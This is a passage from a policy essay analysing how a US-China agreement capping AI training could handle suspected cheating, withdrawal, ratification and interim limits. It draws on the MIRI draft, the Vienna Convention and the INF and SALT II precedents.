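The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. This right would have been of little use under Paris, where missing a target breaks no obligation. The normal procedure is also slow for AI, because a government must give three months' notice except in urgent cases. A clause written for an AI agreement could define which violations count, shorten the notice to days and limit the response. For example, if China barred inspectors from one data centre, the United States could bar them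 from one of its own while keeping its cap on training.

The MIRI draft has no such clause in its articles on disputes, enforcement or withdrawal. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask the Executive Council to find a violation, but the council needs both members' consent, and those articles don't require an accused member to recuse itself. The United States could therefore obtain a finding against China only if China consented.

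It could also leave, but the draft requires 12 months' notice, and during that time a departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. This applies even if it leaves because the other country cheated. The notice period is as long as the entire American lead, by Trump's lower estimate.

The draft's remaining option is "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. These normally come after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A government may act on "credible evidence" without the council's approval, and the others agree not to retaliate. Neither country seems likely to accept an attack on its territory on those terms, and both have nuclear weapons.

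Scher and colleagues leave out a right to resume training because they believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, answering a violation by joining the race makes the disaster more likely. But a government that fully shared this belief would gain nothing by cheating. The difficult case is a government that only partly shares it, which would want to know that it could stop restraining itself if the other side did.

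A right to suspend could end the agreement without bringing the violator back into compliance, as happened with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States left that treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer keep to the treaty's limits. A government that wanted to escape its own limit could also invent a breach by the other side. Requiring it to publish its evidence and wait a few days for inspectors before suspending would make that harder, but it would also give a real cheater a few more days.

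Scher and colleagues mention hardware that could replace some of these legal steps, though they leave it out of the draft. Each country could let the other install a switch that could permanently shut down its large chip clusters, or chips could require regular approval from both governments to keep working. This would make each country's computing depend physically on the other's consent, but it would tempt a government with hidden chips to switch off its rival's just before breaking the agreement. Military users would probably also refuse such chips.

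### The American route

The MIRI team called its earlier text a "treaty" and its later one an "agreement", but the name does not determine how a US president could join. Obama's route into the Paris Agreement would be harder to follow for AI, because his lawyers could rely on a Senate-approved convention and the Clean Air Act, and no comparable convention or statute covers AI training. A president could probably agree alone to exchange testing methods, but a binding cap on private companies would almost certainly need new legislation.

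The Arms Control and Disarmament Act may also stand in the way. It bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant" way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unsettled whether the Act would cover a cap on training AI models.

A treaty would be hard to get through the Senate and might not last, since even the Senate's unanimous vote for the climate convention in 1992 did not keep the United States in it. Congress could instead pass a bill that approves a congressional-executive agreement and writes the cap into domestic law. A later president could decline to enforce that law but could not repeal it alone. It might therefore reassure Chinese leaders wondering whether American restraint would survive the next election more than a treaty approved by 67 senators would.

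American officials, by contrast, would learn little from a Chinese vote to ratify an AI agreement. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the Paris Agreement on the morning of the Hangzhou ceremony. A vote that easy to arrange is weak evidence of how long China's leaders would keep a limit on AI, so inspections would have to provide most of the assurance.

### Before the agreement takes effect

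A clause that delays entry into force until both countries join protects the one that joins first, but it lets developers continue until the other joins. It may even cause them to rush. The MIRI draft caps further training of any model built before entry into force at 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model, so a company that expected the agreement would have good reason to finish its largest model before that date. The earlier version gave countries 120 days after entry into force to gather their large chip clusters into declared facilities, which would also have given them time to hide some.

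The two governments could agree to a 90-day pause while they completed ratification, which would lapse unless both renewed it. This would work like a right to suspend, because either side could end the pause without proving a breach. If one side cheated throughout, the other would lose three months, which is a quarter of the American lead by Trump's lower figure.

SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for keeping limits that are not yet in force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, and both kept to most of its limits for several years even though the US Senate never voted on it. In 1982 President Reagan said that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He abandoned the limits in 1986, accusing the Soviets of violations. The arrangement relied on satellites to count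 missile silos and bombers, but satellites cannot detect what a chip is computing.

Scher and colleagues describe less demanding steps that could come first. The two countries would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would then test inspection methods together before accepting a cap. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles the first of these steps.

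Scher and colleagues also want governments to estimate each other's stocks of chips before any agreement takes effect. Chips are easier to count before a treaty gives either country a reason to hide them, and without that count inspectors could not tell how many were missing.
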